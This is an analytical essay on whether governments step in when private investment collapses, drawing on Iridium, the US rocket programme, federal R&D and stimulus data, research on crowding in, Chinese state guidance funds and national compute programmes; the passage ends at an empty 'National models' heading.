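The Pentagon became Iridium's anchor customer, a buyer whose guaranteed orders keep a supplier in business. The American government still provided 23.6 percent of revenue in 2009, when Iridium had 369,000 subscribers, according to the company's annual report, Iridium Communications' *Form 10-K* (2010). The Pentagon later signed a seven-year contract worth $738.5 million, or about $105 million a year. By Iridium's count, military subscribers had grown from about 51,000 to more than 125,000 under the previous contract.

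### Rockets without commercial customers

The government paid far more when it needed a supplier to keep producing. In 1995 the US Air Force began a programme to replace its ageing rockets. It planned to choose one company, but in November 1997 the Pentagon decided to keep two, Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Forecasters expected enough commercial satellites to give both companies plenty of customers, who would share the fixed costs of factories and launch pads. Iridium had helped create that optimism by recently buying launches for dozens of satellites.

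In October 1998 the Air Force awarded Boeing and Lockheed Martin $500 million each for development and ordered 28 launches from them for a total of $2.03 billion. The fixed prices assumed that commercial customers would come, but few did. Some time after 2000, Furniss reported in Flightglobal that the two companies' rocket families had fewer than 12 commercial launches booked in total.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Defense Space Activities* (2004) that the programme's estimated cost had risen by $13.3 billion from a baseline of $18.8 billion. Price rises that officials attributed to the missing commercial market made up $7.8 billion, or 59 percent, of the increase. Wrong inflation assumptions and heavier satellites accounted for much of the rest. American law required the defence secretary either to certify a programme with such overruns as essential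 to national security or to let it end. He certified this one in April 2004, using an estimate that assumed 137 launches, down from 181 in earlier plans.

In March 2005 the Pentagon stopped relying on commercial demand. It split its business with Lockheed Martin and Boeing into two contracts each, one that paid for launch infrastructure at cost plus a fee and another that bought the launches. The infrastructure contracts were worth $815 million over 24 months for Lockheed Martin and $674 million over 16 months for Boeing, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force awards EELV Boeing ELC contract*. The companies merged their government launch businesses at the end of 2006, which ended the competition that the Pentagon had kept two suppliers to preserve.

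An organisation has what economists call a soft budget constraint when it expects a rescue and so does not stop when it loses money. The rocket makers were close to this position. A senior Air Force official told Congress that neither company should enter a "death spiral of trying to be competitive or face extinction". One cost estimate included repaying the companies' losses on earlier contracts, although the programme office objected that the companies should bear those losses. American policy required government satellites to fly on American-made rockets, so the Pentagon could not credibly threaten to abandon them.

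The 2005 contracts required the companies to give the Air Force certified cost data, which it had never been able to collect under the old commercial terms. But in 2007 the Pentagon reclassified the programme as being in its maintenance phase, so it no longer had to send cost and performance data to the department's oversight offices. GAO's *Space Acquisitions* (2008) reported that officials considered their latest estimate of the programme's lifetime cost unrealistic. They were not required to produce a new one.

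The launch programme was not a race either. One of the two rockets used an engine made only by a Russian factory, and auditors treated this as a supply risk. The Pentagon planned to have the same engine made in the United States under a joint arrangement, rather than try to outbuild Russia.

Iridium resembles a government paying to keep finished data centres running after their owners fail. The rocket programme is closer to a government that wants a developer to keep building new generations of models. Even in that case the gap was modest by AI standards, since $7.8 billion over a programme running to 2020 is about half a billion dollars a year.

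### Research spending from 2000 to 2004

Beyond these two companies, the wider question is whether federal research money made up for what companies as a whole stopped spending. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) measures American research and development by who pays and who does the work. The first three columns of figures below come from its *U.S. R&D expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*. The defence column comes from its *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function*, converted using the same price index. That column counts money authorised for each financial year, including money for buildings and equipment, so it is not simply a part of the federal column.

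| Year | Paid for by companies | Paid for by the federal government | Federal money spent by companies | Defence research budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 255.7 | 92.5 | 23.5 | 59.4 |
| 2001 | 253.4 | 99.2 | 22.7 | 62.1 |
| 2002 | 239.3 | 104.4 | 21.7 | 71.2 |
| 2003 | 241.8 | 110.6 | 23.1 | 82.7 |
| 2004 | 242.0 | 114.8 | 25.6 | 89.0 |

*Billions of 2017 dollars.*

Company-funded research fell by $16.4 billion between 2000 and 2002. Wolfe (2004), in *Largest Single-Year Decline in U.S. Industrial R&D Expenditures Reported for 2002*, called the drop in that last year the largest since the survey of industrial research began in 1953. Federal research spending rose by $12.0 billion over the same two years, which gives a replacement share of

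$12.0 billion ÷ $16.4 billion ≈ 0.73.

That is an impressive number, and it is misleading. Federal money that companies themselves received for research fell by $1.8 billion, so for them the share was

−$1.8 billion ÷ $16.4 billion ≈ −0.11.

Universities received $5.2 billion of the increase, the government's own laboratories received $5.0 billion, and the rest went to federally funded research centres and non-profit organisations. An engineer laid off by a telecom company could not easily move to a cancer laboratory. By 2004 federal money reaching companies was $2.1 billion above its 2000 level, equal to about 15 percent of the remaining $13.8 billion fall in company funding.

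The figures for money reaching companies may be too low, because federal agencies have tended to report paying companies more for research than the companies report receiving. The two sides classify the same contracts differently. Research statistics also leave out capital spending, which probably creates a larger bias in the other direction. Telecom companies cut spending on cables, switches and masts far more deeply than spending on research, and including those cuts in the table would make the private loss bigger and every replacement share closer to zero.

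### The bust and the September 2001 attacks

Defence research spending grew fast in these years, but most of the first large increase was planned before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Physics Today's *Federal R&D Tops $103 Billion but Physics Stays Flat* put the Pentagon's research budget for the 2002 financial year at $50.1 billion, up $7.4 billion. Congress added $1.7 billion of that increase. The other $5.7 billion or so, 77 percent of the total, was in the request that President Bush had finished revising in the summer of 2001. Bush had campaigned on more military research, and missile defence was a priority. Government spending on counterterrorism research nearly tripled in 2002, but only to $1.5 billion.

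The September 11 attacks matter more for 2003. MIT Technology Review's *Dollars for Antiterrorism R&D* linked them to a $9.1 billion rise in defence research, the department's largest ever. Wars in Afghanistan and Iraq followed. Even then, the money did not go to the kind of work the bust had interrupted. Physics Today's *War, Terrorism, and National Security Shape Bush R&D Budget in FY 2004* noted that the president's proposal would significantly cut the Pentagon's basic and applied research. The growth was in developing weapons and other equipment.

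The bust probably worked against higher defence budgets, because it cut tax receipts. Missile defence and terrorism clearly drove the increases, and the technology companies' losses seem to have had little influence. Had share prices held up, the defence budget would probably have grown by about as much. The episode therefore fits the pattern of the 1980s, when American research budgets followed fear of an enemy, except that the main enemy was now a terrorist network with no technology programme to race against.

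### Stimulus money in 2009 and 2010

The recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis is a clearer test because Congress did set out to replace private spending then. The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 provided extra money for research, among other things, and NCSES's *Inflation-Adjusted Federal Budget Authority for R&D Totals $151 Billion in FY 2025* confirms that the federal figures for 2009 and 2010 include it.

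Company-funded research fell by $14.7 billion in 2009, in 2017 dollars, while federal research spending rose by $8.4 billion, equal to 57 percent of that loss. This time some of the increase reached companies, which received $3.4 billion more federal research money than in 2008, equal to 23 percent of the loss. A year later, federal money for company research was $3.2 billion below its 2008 level, and the companies' own spending had fallen slightly further.

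A government that intends to fill a spending gap can fill some of it for about a year. In 2009, though, the whole economy was in trouble and millions of people were out of work, which made a very large spending bill politically possible. A fall in AI spending that left most other businesses healthy would give Congress less reason to act. The sums needed would also be much larger. The $250 billion reference shortfall is well above the roughly $172 billion the federal government spent on all research in 2023.

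### Does public research money draw in private money?

Economists have mostly studied a related question, whether public money reduces private research spending (crowding out) or increases it (crowding in). Crowding out can happen when a company takes a grant for a project it would have paid for anyway, and crowding in can happen when a grant pays for a laboratory that makes the company's next project cheaper.

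Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of such studies in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000). Public money appeared to replace private money in 11 of the 33 sets of results they compared, including 9 of the 19 from studies of individual companies but only 2 of the 14 from studies of whole industries or countries. One reason may be that a company's rivals and suppliers can learn from publicly funded work, and only the broader studies capture that effect.

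Their main complaint was about method, because governments do not hand out research money at random. If officials favour companies that are already growing, public and private spending will rise together even when neither causes the other. If they favour struggling companies, the grants will look harmful.

Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen avoided this problem in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, first circulated in 2019. They used about two decades of data on 26 industries in rich OECD countries, along with separate data on French companies. A country's total defence research budget changes for reasons such as the end of the Cold War or the attacks of 2001, which have little to do with how well its chemical or electronics industry is doing. So they multiplied each industry's usual share of defence research by the change in the national total. This gave a predicted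 change in public money that did not depend on the industry's own prospects, and they measured how private research responded to it.

They found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 percent, company-funded research rose by 5 to 6 percent, an effect known as crowding in. Part of this effect could come from equipment orders, because a defence build-up also increases those and companies may do more research to win them.

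In a hypothetical industry, companies spend $10 billion a year on research and the government adds $2 billion. If the government raises its contribution by 10 percent, or $200 million, an elasticity of 0.5 implies that company spending rises by 5 percent, or $500 million, which is $2.50 of private money for each public dollar. The result depends heavily on the starting amounts. If the government had begun at $10 billion, a 10 percent rise would cost $1 billion and bring in the same $500 million, or 50 cents per dollar. With $25 billion of public money and $828 billion of private money, the formula gives more than $16 for each public dollar. That figure is not credible, because Moretti and colleagues measured industries in which governments pay for a substantial part of the research, which is not the case for AI in 2026.

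In the United States, federal money for company research grew by 18 percent after inflation between 2002 and 2004. An elasticity of 0.5 would imply a rise of about 9 percent in companies' own research spending, but it rose by 1.1 percent. This does not refute the estimate, because company spending might have fallen without the federal money. During a slump, other forces can easily hide a modest amount of crowding in.

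Austan Goolsbee had raised a different problem in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending goes to pay, and it takes years to train a physicist or an aeronautical engineer. When the government suddenly spends more, it mostly bids for the same people, which raises their wages. Goolsbee used American survey data on scientists' and engineers' pay and concluded that standard estimates of what research policy achieves could be 30 to 50 percent too high. Companies that get no public money also have to pay the higher wages, so they can afford less research.

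Something similar would apply to AI chips while demand exceeds supply, since a government that bought more would mostly push up the price or delay another buyer's order. In a bust, engineers are looking for work and factories have spare capacity, so a public dollar buys more research or computing than it would have in the boom. This is a good reason to spend public money in a slump, but it is not evidence that governments do so.

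None of this evidence directly tests whether governments step in when private investment falls after a market correction. The elasticity of 0.5 measures how companies respond to changes in public money. Moretti and colleagues deliberately used changes in public spending that were unrelated to the industry's fortunes, so their estimate could not detect a government rescue even if one had happened. Crowding in also requires companies with money to add. If investors have left because they no longer expect AI to be profitable, a government grant may attract very little private money. In the 1980s, a fall in public money added to the fall in private money.

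One result in their paper does matter for rivalry between states. More government-funded research in one country's industry also raised private research in the same industry abroad. Foreign competitors might have been copying useful results or trying not to fall behind. The estimate cannot separate these explanations, and neither requires anyone to give up caution.

### What a bust does to equipment and staff

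When a company fails, its equipment usually survives, and a buyer who paid little for it can make money at prices that would have ruined the builder. Iridium's competitor Globalstar also went bankrupt, and an investment company bought it for $43 million, according to Smithsonian magazine. Such a purchase determines who controls existing capacity and whether it stays in use, but it adds no new capacity.

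Global Crossing, which had laid fibre-optic cable around the world, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with assets it valued at $22 billion. A company owned by Singapore's state investment fund later paid $250 million for a controlling stake. A Hong Kong firm had also planned to invest but withdrew in 2003 after American officials reviewing the sale raised national-security objections. The US government had a say in who could own the network even though it had invested almost nothing in it. This suggests that a government worried about a rival may care more about who buys failed AI companies than about saving them.

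Optical fibre can also carry traffic for decades once it is in the ground, and engineers can raise its capacity many times over by changing the equipment at each end. Much of the fibre laid during the boom was unused in 2002 but gained customers in the following years as internet traffic grew.

AI chips lose their value much faster than cable does. A newer chip does more work for the same electricity, so at some point running the old one costs more than it earns, even for an owner who got it free. A delay in selling chips after a bankruptcy is therefore expensive. Iridium spent 16 months between bankruptcy and sale. The same delay would use up 27 percent of a chip's useful life if it lasts five years, compared with about 5 percent for a cable that lasts 25 years.

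Owners can sometimes keep such equipment running longer than planned. Iridium's satellites were designed to last five to seven years, but Adams and his engineers extended their expected life from 2005 to 2014 by using the thrusters to spare the fragile gyroscopes. Data-centre operators could likewise keep using old chips to run existing models, where speed matters less, and a government that only wanted to keep using the AI it had could benefit from such a sale. But a developer training a new frontier model on old chips would need more of them, and more electricity, to match a rival with new ones.

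After a bust, staff leave faster than equipment wears out. Iridium could run on a third of its former workforce because its satellites were already in orbit and the design work was finished. An AI developer that lost two-thirds of its researchers could probably still serve its existing models, but it would struggle to build the next one, and a government that later bought its data centre would have to hire those researchers back.

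## China, where state funds took over from venture capital

Little of the American defence money of the early 2000s reached the companies that had lost private funding, but in China after 2021 public money did go to the kind of company that private investors were leaving. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-linked investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to Chinese private-equity funds in 2025. This is weaker evidence that the state steps in than it first appears, because Chinese officials had been investing on a large scale for years before private money left, their own policies drove some of it away, and the total shrank while the state's share of it grew.

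### How private and foreign money left

Foreign investors financed the first generation of Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Wang writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that deals involving foreigners fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023. The South China Morning Post put foreign venture investment at $3.7 billion in 2023, a tenth of its 2021 peak. Domestic investors pulled back less sharply. According to Axios' *China's venture investing had a rough 2022* (2023), deals in dollars fell by 67.6 percent in 2022, to $18 billion, while deals in yuan fell by 36.3 percent, to $51.3 billion.

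The table below shows the money start-ups received and the state's share of new capital for investment funds. The investment figures for 2021 and 2022 come from GlobalData (2023), the 2024 figure from Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024) and the 2025 figure from China Innovation Watch. The state shares come from Chen for 2021 and 2025, Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* for 2023 and Wang for 2024. The sources use different counting methods, so only large changes are informative.

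| Year | Venture money invested in start-ups | State-linked share of new fund capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $107 billion | just under 79 percent |
| 2022 | $57.4 billion | no figure |
| 2023 | no figure | 78 percent |
| 2024 | $26 billion (to mid-September) | 82 percent |
| 2025 | $6.9 billion (first quarter only) | over 90 percent |

The state's share of venture fundraising can rise while the amount it puts in falls. If, for example, funds raised 100 billion yuan in one year and 50 billion in a later year, while the state's share rose from 79 to 90 percent, state money would fall from 79 billion yuan to 45 billion. Something like this probably happened up to 2024, when Wang says venture fundraising sank to its lowest level in almost a decade. It has since recovered. *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China's Venture Ecosystem* (Yue, 2026) reports fundraising of 1.05 trillion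 yuan, about 50 percent more than a year earlier.

The causes were largely political. In 2018 Chinese regulators restricted the wealth-management products that had supplied most domestic private funding, and in 2021 they cracked down on internet companies. They fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) and investigated the ride-hailing company DiDi as it listed in New York, then forced it to delist. GlobalData also blamed China's strict Covid controls. Meanwhile, the United States threatened to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges over auditing disputes, so investors lost their usual way of selling their stakes. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chips. The order took effect only in January 2025, but many investors left in anticipation.

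China's government was partly replacing money that its own rules had driven out, whereas in 1987 and 2000 investors left because products had disappointed them. The rules still work in the state's favour. In June 2026, for the first time in the registration system's 12 years, no new private-equity or venture fund manager was able to register, after the cabinet tightened controls on weak and fraudulent funds. Yue notes that teams with state-owned backers pass the checks more easily because they apply with money already promised.

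### What the state put in

A government guidance fund is a public fund that buys stakes in companies, usually through other funds, to build up industries the government has chosen. Wang cites a total of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) committed to such funds by the end of 2024. This figure measures commitments rather than money paid in, and about 1.3 trillion yuan of it belongs to infrastructure partnerships.

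Most of these funds also predate the private withdrawal, so the state became the dominant investor partly because it kept investing when private investors left. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found that local governments and other public bodies below the national level set up an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and 115 a year after that.

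The central government did add new money:

| National fund | Year | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fund, first phase | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan ($21.8 billion) |
| Chip fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) |
| Chip fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) |
| AI industry fund | 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) |
| Venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) |

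Wang links the third phase of the chip fund to the launch of ChatGPT and notes that the AI fund came days after American export controls. As in the American cases, governments found new money when they feared a rival. Venture capital had begun to fall three years earlier.

A rough replacement share needs an assumption about how fast the funds spend. The third chip phase and the venture fund together hold $61.5 billion. The AI fund drew part of its money from the chip fund, so adding it would count some yuan twice. If the two funds spent everything within five years, that would be $12.3 billion a year, against a fall in venture investment of $49.6 billion between 2021 and 2022:

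$12.3 billion ÷ $49.6 billion ≈ 0.25.

Over ten years the share would be about 12 percent. Local funds would raise it, but much of the chip money goes to building factories and doesn't buy compute directly.

A much larger programme may follow. *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (Virata, 2026) reported in June that the government was planning a state-backed investment of about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) in AI infrastructure, though the programme had not yet begun. Spread over five years, that would be $59 billion a year, or almost a quarter of the $250 billion reference shortfall. "State-backed" investment can include loans from state banks, which borrowers must repay.

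Local governments also subsidise computing directly. Cities including Shanghai and Chengdu issue vouchers that pay part of an AI company's bill for rented computing power, and some provinces have cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips. Totals for investment funds don't include these subsidies.

### The estimate that the state paid for more than half

In June 2025, Bank of America forecast that investment in Chinese AI would reach about $98 billion that year. As Tech Wire Asia reported it, the government would contribute "up to" 400 billion yuan ($56 billion), which left about 300 billion yuan ($42 billion) for companies. Writers on Chinese AI often say that the government supplied the $56 billion, but that figure was a ceiling on spending that had mostly not happened yet.

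Companies spent more than that. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, expects AI capital spending by the companies it tracks to rise 103 percent this year, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). That implies about 460 billion yuan in 2025. If the government did spend its full 400 billion, its share was

400 ÷ (400 + 460) ≈ 0.47,

and if it spent the same again in 2026 the share would drop to about 30 percent. Even these figures draw too clean a line. Rhodium Group's companies include China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, all state-owned, so some of the "company" money is public too. The trend is clearer than the level. Unless state spending has also doubled, companies are paying for a growing part of China's AI build-out.

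### How a guidance fund works

State funds are usually limited partnerships, according to Beraja and colleagues. A government agency acts as the general partner, which manages the fund, makes the investment decisions and can veto a deal. The money comes from taxes, land sales and limited partners, who contribute capital without managing it. Officials call the limited partners' contribution "social capital", but these partners are often state-owned companies or state banks.

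In practice the agency seldom picks companies itself. Beraja and colleagues found that 73 percent of the money passed through intermediate funds. The 2025 venture fund has three tiers. A national company puts money into regional funds for the Beijing area, the Yangtze delta and the southern cities around Hong Kong, and these put money into smaller funds that private venture firms usually run. Wang reports that some public investors still choose the companies themselves or require the private manager to clear every decision with them.

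Local officials also often require a company to put some of the investment back into the local economy, for example by opening a factory there. Officials change posts every three to five years and want results they can show before they move. So a national fund with a nominal life of 15 to 20 years can end up demanding returns in three to five years.

When an investment fails, the founder often has to pay. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, which makes the company buy back the investor's stake with interest if it misses a target such as a stock-market listing. If a public fund invests 50 million yuan at 8 percent simple interest and the company fails to list within five years, the company owes the fund 70 million yuan. In about two-thirds of these contracts the founder is personally liable, and a founder who cannot pay can end up on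 a national debtors' blacklist. The fund bears a loss only after the company and its founder have run out of money.

These contracts are harsher than a government rescue, though local companies also borrow from state banks. According to Rhodium Group's earlier study, banks prefer to roll over bad loans because writing them off would reduce profits, which gives some borrowers a soft budget constraint. Many AI companies got no such help. Wang cites a count of roughly 80,000 AI companies that dissolved or deregistered in two years, most of them presumably tiny.

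### Whether state funds choose well

Beraja and colleagues used commercial investment databases and China's company register to trace 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of intermediaries to 45,419 companies. The funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The "AI company" label is broad, since the researchers searched business descriptions for keywords that included "automation" and "big data". They measured performance by the number of software products each company produced.

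At the time of investment, companies that private funds chose had about three times as much software as those that government funds chose. The state-backed companies' software then grew faster, by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, but private funds' companies still had more in total. Fast percentage growth is easier from a low starting point. If a state-backed company began with two products, 500 percent growth would give it 12, while a private fund's company that began with six and grew by 200 percent would have 18. Counting products also gives a frontier model the same weight as a timetable app.

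Beraja and colleagues found signs that public money drew in private money. Of 4,115 companies that received both, about 71 percent got government money first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought into a company directly than when it had invested through an intermediary. The researchers conclude that private investors treated the government's choice of company as the signal. Government money may also have come first simply because government funds invest at an earlier stage.

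They warn against drawing general policy lessons. China's restrictions on where people can live and the secrecy around its policies make official choices unusually informative to investors, and officials' wide discretion invites corruption. They could not tell whether the results justified the money.

Their data also end in 2023, and the central government is again relying on private investors to follow it. The 2025 venture fund is supposed to attract 1 trillion yuan of regional and private capital, ten times its own size. State-linked investors already supply more than 90 percent of the capital in this market, so much of that money will be public money from another source. There are modest signs of private interest. Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* reported in November 2026 that multinational venture firms were returning through partnerships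 with local government funds.

### Idle data centres

Data centres show the risk of local governments all spending on a national priority at once. The national "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan aimed to put heavy computing in western provinces, where electricity is cheap. According to Wang, developers proposed more than 500 data-centre projects between 2023 and 2024, many of them outside those provinces. Many of the finished centres stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity.

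China was short of AI computing at the same time. Rhodium Group attributes a fall in Tencent's 2025 capital spending to difficulty getting AI chips. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on China's new five-year plan describes scattered data centres competing for the same limited supply. State bodies and companies had preferred to run their own machines, and by one official think tank's measure only about 28 percent of Chinese computing used the cloud, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. A developer training a frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips in one place, so a few hundred older ones in each of fifty cities are of little use.

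The government responded by tightening approvals, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. The new plan calls for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure, which gives central planners more control over location. Use of AI models on Chinese public clouds in the first half of 2025 was nearly five times the total for all of 2024, so some of the empty capacity has probably found customers, but excess capacity remains a problem. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* reported that an official Communist Party publication had warned against building data centres without enough demand.

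Idle capacity also matters for interpreting the replacement share, which measures spending, not computing done. A public data centre running at 25 percent of capacity replaces only a quarter of the work of a fully used private one that cost the same.

### Open models and what stays secret

Chinese developers did not close their models as state investors arrived, so public money does not always make AI more secretive. Wang reports that by March 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, ahead of American ones.

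State ownership of the leading independent developers was growing at the time but still limited. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese company records, examined five of them in August:

- At DeepSeek, a national AI fund holds 0.28 percent. Under the reported terms of a June funding round, it is the only outside investor with a vote. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds 81.6 percent.
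- At Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, 18 government bodies together hold 18.1 percent. None of them appears on the company's own share register, because each invests through a fund or partnership.
- At Zhipu, government bodies hold 4.9 percent and Tsinghua University holds 3.5 percent.
- StepFun took money from Shanghai state investors in January 2026.
- MiniMax's largest outside shareholder is Alibaba.

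None of the five began as a state-owned company. Liang paid for DeepSeek out of his hedge fund, and the company was already publishing its models before the state invested. These cases show that a developer can take some state money and stay open, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if the state were the main owner or customer. The developers also have commercial reasons to publish, because open models attract foreign users who might not trust a Chinese company with their data, and those users supply their own chips.

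Outsiders can run an open-weight model and test its behaviour, but they cannot learn from the weights which data trained it or whether officials asked for changes. Publishing the weights can also make military use harder to trace, since an army can run the model without telling its developer. In June 2026 the US Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. The listing is an American judgement about the companies and does not show which of their models, if any, the Chinese armed forces use.

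Safety testing is also mostly hidden from the public. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their test results, and much of the assessment concerns politically forbidden content. The rules apply regardless of who owns the company, so state investment did not create this secrecy.

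Ownership is somewhat easier to see, partly because of private markets. Zhipu disclosed its government shareholdings in the prospectus for its January 2026 Hong Kong listing. Moonshot had not listed, so WireScreen had to trace each investing fund back to its owners. Private stakes are often hidden too, because many Chinese developers put foreign investors' stakes in an overseas holding company that files nothing in China.

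On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover a restricted model that a company installs overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

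Existing open models would therefore stay open. A new model that used a listed technology would apparently need a licence, so officials could block its publication. The simplified procedure suggests that they do not intend to do so routinely. The draft applies to both private and state-backed developers, and it seems to be motivated more by rivalry with the United States than by the government's shareholdings.

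### Chips and cheap applications before the frontier

Only a minority of the state's money went to frontier models. MERICS (2025), a German research institute on China, found the heaviest state support in semiconductors, while the government left much of the software to large technology companies. Rhodium Group expects even a more aggressive state programme to favour chips over frontier developers. Chips matter for frontier models in the long run because American export controls limit which ones Chinese developers can buy.

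Public money also helped to spread existing AI. After the industry ministry named humanoid robots a priority in November 2023, local governments set up funds for them and more than 150 manufacturers entered the market. China already had at least 130 similar language models by mid-2023, and a price war among their developers cut the price of using one by more than 90 percent. Baidu's chief executive called the competition a waste of computing power. Wang argues that low prices suit a government that wants wide adoption more than high returns.

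The frontier developers were left short of money. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liang as saying of DeepSeek, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". China's AI build-out is only 15 to 20 percent the size of America's, and revenue from the companies' AI laboratories covers less than 8 percent of this year's spending. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium Group's report, expects the shortage of finance to matter more in the long run than the shortage of chips.

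Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argued that China's mix of state and private funding would better protect it from a bust. So far that protection looks limited. By late November 2026 China's STAR 50, an index of technology shares, had fallen 43 percent since July, more than the Nasdaq. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had negative free cash flow in the first half of the year, and Rhodium Group thinks further growth depends on the stock market. State funds can keep chip factories going through a slump, and cheap models may keep spreading. Bego likewise expects China to be better placed to spread and apply AI than to reach the frontier.

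DeepSeek's latest fundraising may be the start of a change. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that powerful state-backed institutions had joined a round of nearly $16 billion in October 2026. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cited company records that name China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors, alongside Tencent and private funds. The whole round was about a sixth of what Anthropic raised by selling shares a few weeks later.

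## National compute programmes in Europe, Asia and the Gulf

Many governments outside the United States and China now have sovereign compute programmes, which pay for, own or secure AI computing under national control. Most of the money goes to computers for researchers, subsidies for private data centres and the training of national models. The Gulf monarchies come closest to replacing private investors with public money, because they also buy shares in American AI developers, much as Chinese state funds do in Chinese ones. On generous assumptions, the main programmes total about a tenth of the $250 billion reference shortfall, and governments had planned nearly all of this spending before share prices fell.

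### Public machines for researchers

EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and more than 30 countries, buys most of Europe's large public supercomputers. The most powerful of them, JUPITER, began operating at the Jülich research centre in western Germany in September 2025. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost around €500 million, which EuroHPC and the German authorities split equally. Scientists compete for time on these machines and pay nothing for it. EuroHPC has also set up "AI factories" at its supercomputing centres to give start-ups computing time and technical help. Stan (2026) counts 19 of them in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*.

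Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine with 5,448 Nvidia chips, in Bristol in July 2025. Academic researchers can use it for free. Ministers had also promised the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, priority access to the national machines. Publicly owned compute can therefore make safety testing easier, contrary to the forecast that public money weakens safety limits. But Isambard-AI is a research service, so we can infer little from it about a government that owns a frontier developer.

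British spending on public supercomputers has followed the national budget more than the AI market. In August 2024, while AI shares were booming, a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessors had never set the money aside. Ten months later it restored up to £750 million for Edinburgh. In July 2025 it promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030 and a twentyfold expansion of the computing capacity reserved for AI research.

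JUPITER and Isambard-AI suit university science, small models and testing other people's models, but they are too small to train frontier models. The European Commission wants at least 100,000 chips at each of the sites it is planning for frontier training, about four times as many as JUPITER has.

### Subsidies for private data centres

The European Commission opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. The plan totals about €30 billion, of which the EU and its member states would pay €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) puts the public share at $11.4 billion, which implies about $34 billion for the whole plan. Stan reports that the sites would more than double the EU's AI compute.

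The Commission intends them for training frontier models, but the budget per site is small:

$34 billion ÷ 7 ≈ $4.9 billion.

Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre costs more than five times as much as one gigafactory. At Nebius's price of about $50 billion per gigawatt, the seven gigafactories would have roughly 0.7 gigawatts of capacity in total.

Only about €1 billion of the public money was firmly committed when bidding opened, according to Stan. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reported that the EU would invest €5 billion and that France planned to contribute €100 million. Member states would have to find the other €5 billion, of which France, the EU's second-largest economy, would cover 2 percent.

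In 2025 South Korea's government invited companies to help build a national AI computing centre costing more than ₩2 trillion (about $1.4 billion). It wanted to hold 51 percent and to be able to make its partners buy that stake back later. Nobody bid in either of the first two rounds. A group led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's computer-services company, came forward only after the government cut its share to under 30 percent and dropped the buyback. Private investors were keen on AI at the time, so a government that wants both control and private money may find it even harder to attract bidders in a slump.

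Canada's 2024 budget provided C$2 billion over five years for compute, split between public machines, private data centres and help with small companies' computing bills. The first large award, up to C$240 million, went to Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, to rent capacity in a new Canadian data centre. The programme was meant to make Canada more independent, but CoreWeave, an American neocloud, agreed to run the data centre. CoreWeave was one of the weakest borrowers in the industry, and its bonds traded at distressed prices in October 2026.

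India subsidises the use of computing power instead of the construction of data centres. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, private cloud companies buy the chips and the government pays up to 40 percent of approved users' bills. Companies had made about 38,000 chips available on these terms by late 2025. The state avoids owning idle data centres, but it relies on the cloud companies to keep buying chips.

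### National models

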